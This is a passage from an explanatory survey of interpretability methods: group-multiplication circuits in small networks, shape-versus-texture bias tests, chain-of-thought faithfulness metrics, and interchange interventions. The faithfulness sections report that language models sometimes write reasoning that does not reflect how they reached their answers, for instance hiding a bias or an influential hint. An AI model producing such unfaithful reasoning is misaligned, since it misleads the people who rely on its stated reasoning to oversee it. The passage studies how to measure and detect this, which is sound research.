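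A *matrix representation* assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. With three cards, the matrix with rows 0 1 0, 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 can represent swapping the first two, because it turns the list (x, y, z) into (y, x, z). A representation is *irreducible* if it does not split into smaller ones. The representation made of matrices like this one does split, because they all leave lists like (x, x, x) unchanged. For five cards, removing that part leaves 4 × 4 matrices called the *standard representation*. The *sign representation* assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including these two.

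A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, and its *cosets* divide the whole group into equal parts. For example, two of the six permutations of three cards keep the third card in place, and these two form a subgroup. It has three cosets, each containing the two permutations that send the third card to the same position. In S5, grouping the 120 permutations by where they send any one card gives five cosets of 24.

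The networks receive two permutations, a and b, and give a logit to each possible answer c. The right answer is ab, the result of applying b first and then a. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then passes the sum through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

### The representation algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks look up the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiply them to get R(ab), and then compute

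logit of c = trace of R(abc⁻¹).

The *trace* is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ leaves every card where it was, so its matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, this trace is the Clock formula multiplied by 2.

Their main S5 network used only the sign and standard representations. The formula for these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the input weights and about 94 per cent in the output weights. Ablation seemed to confirm the algorithm. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard R(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving every answer the same logit.

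The fit was much weaker in other networks. Four S5 networks of this design, trained from different random starting points, scored 85, 60, 59 and 39 per cent. The networks that scored 85 and 59 per cent used the same two representations and had similar losses. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the low scores to ReLU, which can only approximate multiplication and leaves extra terms in the logits. They worked out how the neurons multiply signs, but not how the neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. In the main network, only 11 per cent of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation matched R(ab), while 77 per cent matched R(a) or R(b) alone.

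### The coset circuit

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 with the same design. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether ab moves the card in position 5 to position 1. The first permutation, b, moves that card to some position k. The second, a, moves the card in some position m to position 1. The card therefore gets from 5 to 1 only if k and m are the same. Suppose the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts the value of k from the value of m, which gives zero if the positions match. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the card has not gone to position 1, and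 the output weights favour answers that put it elsewhere. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any permutation.

Chughtai's main scores cannot distinguish this circuit from matrix multiplication:

- **Input weights.** Any quantity that depends only on where one card goes is a combination of entries of the standard matrices, once its mean is removed. The example neuron would therefore match the standard representation perfectly without multiplying any matrices.
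- **Logits.** The trace of a standard matrix is the number of cards the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The trace of R(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position, minus 1. Stander and colleagues suggest that the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. For these cosets, that is the same number without the "minus 1", so the two formulas fit any set of logits equally well.
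- **Ablation.** Removing the standard representation from the neurons' activity also disables the coset circuit.

Stander and colleagues also found evidence for the coset algorithm. The representation algorithm does not explain why a neuron's inputs would take only a few values. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a type of subgroup. The team found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation.

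They then changed the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset circuit, and the results matched their predictions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on a negative control, networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so a coset circuit is impossible. The interventions still affected these networks in the same direction as the original ones.

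| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both groups. Stander and colleagues had counted this as evidence against the representation algorithm, which does not predict it. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate. The coset account passed interventions that could have refuted it, but the results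 did little to support it.

### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. The standard matrices for four cards rotate and reflect a tetrahedron, so each matrix rearranges the four corners. For five cards, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a *ρ-set* (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation). In the example neuron, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five points along a line. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation.

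Their account adds a description of how the neurons work together. All 25 checks have equal weight and use the same line, and therefore the same five values. This also helps explain why networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than its other irreducible representation made of 4 × 4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 points and needs 100 neurons, in networks with only 128.

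The ρ-set circuit and the trace formula predict different logits for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer differs from the right one only in having two cards swapped. The ρ-set circuit lowers that answer's logit by the difference between the two cards' values after the first permutation, so swapping cards with values 4 and −4 lowers it by 8, while swapping cards with values 4 and 2 lowers it by only 2. Under the trace formula, both swaps lower the logit by the same amount.

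With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the trace formula would explain 53 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network that follows the ρ-set circuit perfectly. No other choice of five values raises this above 57 per cent. Adding a small sign circuit, which the trace formula fits exactly, brings the total to around 60 per cent. Two of Chughtai's four S5 networks scored 59 and 60 per cent, which is about what these two circuits together would produce, although the scores had looked like imperfect matrix multiplication. The main network's 85 per cent is too high for a single ρ-set circuit of this kind. That network may have used several lines at once, as Wu and colleagues later found in some of their networks.

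A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence unless the rival formula fits the same networks worse. In modular addition, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in a network that actually used the Pizza algorithm. If two formulas differ only by a constant, as the trace and the count of shared cosets do, researchers can't tell them apart by measuring the logits and have to look at the neurons.

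### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations with a stricter method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The aim is to use an explanation to prove that a network reaches some level of accuracy, with less computation than trying every input would take.

A program called a *verifier* builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the idealized network's *margin*, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. Because the verifier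 checks the explanation against the real weights, a wrong explanation can only make the guaranteed minimum low, not false.

For the ρ-set circuit, the margin is the same for every input, so the verifier needs to run the idealized network only once. Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them. For most of the others, the guaranteed accuracy was 0, although their actual accuracy was close to 100 per cent. A verifier based on cosets gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0 for every network.

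On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks departed from the ρ-set account, either because their neurons used more than one line or because some of the 25 checks were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. An ordinary fit score could easily have hidden these departures, since all 100 networks had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier teams described.

However, the guarantee of 0 shows only that the coset account is less complete, not that it is false. Stander's account leaves many of the weights unspecified, so Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions about them, some of which they concede may have been too pessimistic. They were also comparing their own explanation with their own translation of Stander's.

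Beyond S5, the ρ-set account failed to describe 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four cards and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, the even permutations of five cards. Wu and colleagues also could not obtain useful guarantees about loss, which depends on a network's confidence as well as its answers. The 0.75-second figure excludes the time needed to find the explanation. They ran that search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee.

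Larger models are harder still. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no discernible structure add up over a proof until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Researchers have also had to write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies automated verification to language models, mainly GPT-2. It compares parts of the model with the more interpretable networks researchers substitute for them and finds substantial gaps in every layer. Training with verification in mind reduced the gaps by 90 per cent.

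### Later theory

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the ρ-set account. The paper studies an idealized training process for networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It proves that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The neuron's weights also take the rank-one form that Wu and colleagues had observed, in which each input weight is a position along a line.

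*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) overstates the similarity when it describes a similar rank-one result as essentially equivalent to Wu's main claim. A rank-one neuron is constant on cosets only if some permutation other than the identity leaves its point in place, and for most points no such permutation exists. The theorem of He and colleagues doesn't supply this condition either, and their full description of how neurons combine covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes predicting which representations a network will learn as an open problem, because they vary with the random starting point.

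## Texture bias and use of written reasoning: scores confounded by other properties

The scores for modular addition and group multiplication came from studying small networks in detail. With larger networks, researchers often infer the mechanism from behaviour, by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. They use one such test to classify image classifiers as relying on shape or texture, and others to judge whether language models use the reasoning they write before answering. Later work found that the scores from these tests also depend on other properties, such as how well the image classifier recognises the test images and how accurate the language model is.

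### A cat with an elephant's skin

A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) applies small filters across an image and combines the results over many layers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, recognise objects by their shape, as many researchers believed. They used 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, in which a style-transfer program gave the shape of one object the surface of another. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

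The researchers had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But the CNNs had not been trained on such pictures, so their failures might have had little to do with shape. The cue-conflict images look more like photographs, and they combine only objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly in separate images.

The score is called *shape bias*:

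shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. To check that the repainting had this effect, they trained a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right category for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 10 per cent of repainted ones. Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The score therefore rises after a change that should make a network use texture less, though other changes may affect it too.

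### The answers that shape bias leaves out

Suppose a network sees 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives the shape category for 150, the texture category for 350 and some other category for 500. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 350), or 30 per cent, and the 500 other answers don't affect the score.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 350 | 500 | 30% |
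| Worse at both | 30 | 70 | 900 | 30% |
| Worse at texture only | 150 | 150 | 700 | 50% |

The network that is worse at recognising both shape and texture has the same shape bias as the original, although it recognises only a fifth as many shapes. The network that is worse only at texture appears to rely more on shape, but it names the shape no more often than the original.

Real tests can discard half the answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet-trained CNNs, on average, name the shape in 20 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30 per cent when their answers are limited to a preselected list of categories. When all of ImageNet's categories are allowed, the figures fall to 4 and 21 per cent. Dividing the shape figure by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of 40 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent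 with the full one. The networks and images are the same, so the difference is method variance.

Many of the images are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues noted. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People's shape bias of 95.9 per cent may therefore be partly due to textures they could not make out.

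Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged some networks by reducing the precision of their stored numbers from 32 bits to as few as 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. When they tested shape and texture with separate images, sensitivity to both fell. The higher shape bias was a side effect of the damage, much as in the last row of the table.

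The separate images belong to a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network's score is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right category, so ranking it second scores 1/2. On this benchmark, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Choosing categories with harder textures would lower the 0.49, so the separate scores for shape and texture are more informative.

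Higher shape bias on cue-conflict images tends to go with lower accuracy among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but with higher accuracy among different architectures trained in the same way. A researcher who pooled all these networks and applied a single statistical correction for accuracy could easily get the wrong result.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three other faults in the cue-conflict test. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. The texture also fills the background, which gives it an advantage in a CNN that pools evidence from the whole image. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

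Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, the shape of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names.

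| Share of accuracy kept after disrupting | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when local shape was removed, so Burgert and colleagues rejected the idea that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

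The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with *global* shape, and their definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, such as many bottles side by side. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would therefore count as texture in the earlier paper. The basic ResNet-50 kept nearly equal shares of its accuracy for global shape (83 per cent) and texture (80 per cent).

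The tests also measure different properties, preference for texture and reliance on it. Suppose a network can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its outline. It could always follow the stripes when the two conflict, which is a complete preference for texture, yet still recognise every zebra with the stripes removed, which means it does not rely on texture at all. Burgert and colleagues drew this distinction, and Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, use it to argue that the two findings need not contradict each other.

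### How much each operation removes

The suppression test has its own confound, because one operation may destroy more information than another. Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that this happened. By their measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 per cent of an image's shape, while the smoothing filter left 52 per cent of its texture. Accuracy could have fallen more after shuffling because shuffling removed more information.

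Jiang and colleagues tried to equalise the doses. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and calculated how far apart the categories were, relative to the spread within each category. Their index of damage is

1 − (separation after the operation / separation before it).

If the separation falls from 2 to 1, the index is 0.5. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar values of the index. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

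This reverses Burgert's conclusion, but matching the doses may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations, replacing shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur. In a preliminary test with each new operation at one fixed strength and no matching, blurring already harmed four of the five CNNs more than warping did. Applying the index to Burgert's original operations would show how much difference the matching makes.

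Blurring also affects shape, reducing one measure of it to 57 per cent of its original value. The index may be unreliable as well, since the researchers fitted it to the same 800 images with up to 512 dimensions. A fit that flexible will pick up accidental features of those images, and an operation that disturbs those features will look more damaging than it is. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the operations and reference features they chose. Whether CNNs seem to rely more on shape or on texture currently depends on how the researcher removes each one.

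### Two image networks with similar accuracy

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured networks' use of global shape without setting it against texture. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both images. The patches are identical, so it has to use their arrangement. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1 per cent of the time.

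Two of the 86 networks tested have the same basic architecture, the image transformer ViT-B/16, and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Both images right |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| Images with text (SigLIP) | 74.96% | 77.78% |

Accuracy on ImageNet cannot explain this gap, but training data might. The test images look like paintings, and the network trained on images with text may have been more familiar with that style. Other evidence suggests that the score reflects global shape. A network that can only use small patches scored near chance, as a negative control should. In another high-scoring network, the score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers to nearby patches, but changed little when they restricted it to distant patches.

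Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias, had little or no effect on this score. Across all the networks, the correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so they share about 41 per cent of their variance. That is modest convergent validity for two scores that researchers describe as measuring shape.

### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

Accuracy is an even bigger problem in tests of language models' reasoning. A *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

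In their *early answering* test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably had little influence. In the *adding mistakes* test, they corrupted one sentence and let the model continue. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population that own at least four. The original reasoning reached the right answer, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers' program changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The changed answer counts as evidence that the model was using its reasoning. But 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is, so a model that followed the corrupted reasoning and then picked the closest option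 would have kept its original answer and seemed to ignore the reasoning.

Each test's score is 0 if the changes never affect the answer and higher if they often do. The table shows five of the eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues gave to a 175-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
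| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two tests rank the tasks almost identically. But both edit the same text and check the same final answer, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity. The ranking also nearly matches the tasks' order of difficulty. Across all eight tasks, the rank correlation between the early answering score and accuracy without reasoning is −0.92.

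The model's accuracy limits how often reasoning can change its answers. On ARC Easy, the model is wrong 4 per cent of the time with reasoning and 4 per cent without it. Its two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so reasoning can change at most 8 per cent of its answers, regardless of how the model works.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a score that took less computation, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. They acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the models reached their answers.

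### Correcting for favourite letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of openly available models. In one family, Pythia, the smallest and largest models kept their answers most often. This V-shaped pattern was like Lanham's, but the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

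Small models turned out to have another reason for repeating an answer. When they could not solve a question, they tended to choose a favourite letter, such as A, with or without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the answer options and asking again without reasoning:

corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling.

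After the correction, the weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the score closely followed accuracy. The share of its variance explained by accuracy (R²) rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues doubted that higher accuracy automatically makes a model's reasoning less faithful, and advised against using the score to measure faithfulness.

The correction probably creates part of this correlation, as an example with two hypothetical models shows. Both models answer four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the answer letters.

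| Model | Accuracy | Unchanged by reasoning | Unchanged by shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

Reasoning never changes either model's answer, and both have the same uncorrected score. The corrected score is four times as high for the knowledgeable model, because shuffling moves the right answer to a new letter and the model picks that letter instead. The correction therefore raises scores more when accuracy is higher, so the R² of 0.740 is weak evidence that the *original* score measures accuracy. The original R² of 0.025 does not rule this out, since a V-shaped relationship can produce a straight-line correlation near zero.

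### When a correlation with accuracy is a problem

Even a strong correlation with accuracy would not by itself invalidate a measure of dependence on written reasoning. A model that can already answer a question correctly has less need for written reasoning, so a valid measure *should* fall as accuracy without reasoning rises. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, by contrast, creativity and arithmetic knowledge were unrelated by definition.

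Other explanations predict the same correlation. The score may be mathematically limited, as on ARC Easy, or larger models may differ in some aspect of training that affects both accuracy and the score. Testing more models of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

The deciding comparison is between models that are equally accurate but use their written reasoning differently. Suppose a researcher trains one model to accept whatever conclusion its reasoning reaches, and another to answer from the question alone, regardless of what its reasoning says. If both are 80 per cent accurate, a difference in their scores cannot come from a difference in accuracy. The researcher should also compare models that use reasoning in the same way but differ in accuracy, which should get similar scores. Together, these comparisons form a two-by-two design that crosses mechanism with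 accuracy.

The models must match in accuracy both with and without reasoning. A model whose accuracy rises from 30 to 80 per cent when it reasons must change at least half of its answers, while one that is 80 per cent accurate either way can change at most 40 per cent. The same-answer score would therefore separate these two models on accuracy alone.

Matching in this way also shows how the tests differ. If both models can reach 80 per cent without writing anything, neither needs its reasoning, and the same-answer score may hardly distinguish them. Adding a mistake should still change the answers of the model that follows its text, because a model can follow its reasoning without needing it. The two image tests differ in the same way, since a network can prefer texture without relying on it. Cutting reasoning short removes a source of information, as smoothing away texture does. Adding a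 mistake makes the text conflict with what the model already knows, as a cue-conflict image makes texture conflict with shape.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of roughly this kind by other researchers, who found that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Faithfulness scores can therefore change without a change in accuracy. To show that the scores track the use of reasoning, the researchers would also need independent evidence that the training changed that use.

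### Comparing individual answers

Newer studies often score single answers instead of whole models, which makes accuracy easier to hold constant. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, includes only questions that the model answered correctly. But this excludes the wrong answers, where people find most of the unfaithful reasoning.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides human judgements of faithfulness for the reasoning of four language models. On its logic questions, early answering agreed with those judgements about as well as chance, scoring from −15 to 13 across the four models on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding mistakes did somewhat better, at 6 to 30.

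Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, separated the right and wrong answers in the same benchmark. People had judged the reasoning unfaithful for 45 per cent of the wrong answers but only 14 per cent of the right ones. The table shows how well three signals detect unfaithful reasoning in 633 of the answers. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful case gets a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

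| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | — | — |
| Removing steps rarely affects the answer | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Simply knowing whether an answer was wrong worked at least as well as every specialised metric tested. Only the language model judge did better. The judge still performed above chance within each group, where correctness is constant, so it was detecting something besides wrong answers.

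The step-removal score did worse than guessing, especially on correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step and reach the same answer, so the score counts good reasoning as unfaithful.

Human judgements are an imperfect standard because the annotators could not see the models' internal computation and may have judged reasoning unfaithful merely because it was faulty. The researchers therefore also tested cases where a hint had changed a model's answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The step-removal score pointed in the wrong direction there too.

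Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models looked less faithful, but on this benchmark, right answers look more faithful. Comparing models can give different results from comparing answers, but "faithful" also means different things here. Bentham and colleagues used it for whether the reasoning changes the answer, while this benchmark uses it for whether a reader thinks the reasoning accounts for the answer.

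Other scores with similar names also disagree. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares a score modelled on early answering with one that measures whether a model settles on an answer internally at the same time as it does in writing. Across 56 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two scores was 0.048. The paper treats them as complementary, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses either as a general measure of faithfulness.

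*CASE* (2026), which proposes a method for making reasoning more faithful, still uses early answering as one of its four measures of success. A model scores higher if it is less able to answer before its reasoning is complete. Training that only made the model worse at answering unaided would also raise the score, so papers should report accuracy without reasoning alongside it.

The early findings about model size are weak evidence about current systems, because the models that Lanham and Bentham tested, unlike many later ones, were not trained to reason at length. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that such "thinking" models are generally more faithful than others, though they still sometimes justify an answer without disclosing the bias behind it. For these models too, measured faithfulness depends on the choice of test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes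 an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Bentham and colleagues suggested a test for models that do not need their written reasoning because they hold the same information in their parameters. A researcher would find the parameters that store the content of a reasoning step, alter them and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the step probably describes information that the model uses, even if deleting the step from the written reasoning has no effect. They also proposed altering randomly chosen parameters as a control, because damage to any part of a model can change its answers. *Lie to Me* describes a similar, later method that makes a model unlearn individual steps.

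## Proofs about what scores can identify

In tests of texture bias and written reasoning, researchers infer a network's mechanism from its answers. They can also test a proposed mechanism by changing the computation inside the network and observing the effect. These interventions should give stronger evidence, but a mathematical proof and an exhaustive search of tiny networks both show that rival algorithms can pass this second kind of test on the same network.

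### Two programs for exclusive-or

*Exclusive-or* takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one is 1. An *exclusion program* computes it as (a or b) and not (a and b). A *two-case program* computes it as (a and not b) or (b and not a).

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
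| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give identical outputs, so a researcher might try to tell which one a network uses by looking for the intermediate values in its activations. A probe can't show this. If the activations differ for the four inputs, a flexible enough probe can memorise which activations go with which input, and then predict all four intermediate values. Here even a very simple probe can predict them from the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. For example, "a and b" is 1 when a + b is more than 1.5, and "a and not b" is 1 when a − b is more than 0.5.

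The two programs behave differently if someone replaces an intermediate value. Suppose the input is a = 1, b = 0, and the replacement comes from a run with a = 0, b = 1. In the two-case program, replacing "a and not b" changes it from 1 to 0. Neither case now holds, so the output falls to 0. In the exclusion program, the intermediate values are the same for both inputs, so no replacement from that run can change the output.

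### Interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* is a framework built on this idea. A network implements an algorithm, in this sense, if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as "a and not b", and a group of neurons that might hold it.
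2. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, the *source*, and record the variable's value and the neurons' activations.
3. Run both on another input, the *base*, but replace the variable and the activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same output.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match. It can be high even if the chosen neurons have no effect. With exclusive-or, there are 16 pairs, and replacing "a and not b" changes the two-case program's output in only 5 of them. A network that computes exclusive-or correctly would therefore score 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, even if the chosen neurons had no effect. Researchers can lower this figure to 50 per cent by choosing pairs so that half of the outputs should change.

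Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers add an *alignment map*. This is a reversible function, φ, that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. They exchange some entries on the new list and reverse the map:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(base), with some entries taken from φ(source)).

The network then continues from the new activations. In *distributed alignment search*, a method devised by Geiger and colleagues, training adjusts the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The map is usually a rotation, which is a kind of linear map, so each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones.

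*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network holds each variable. A stricter definition, *constructive* abstraction, requires a separate group of neurons for each variable. Alignment maps relax this requirement, because the variables need separate entries only in the rewritten list of activations.

### A perfect score for any algorithm

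Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that IIA cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task if researchers place no limits on the map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- The network is *input-injective*, which means that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. No layer loses information about the input.
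- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that performs the task has an alignment map that gives it perfect IIA, as long as the replacement values come from runs on real inputs.

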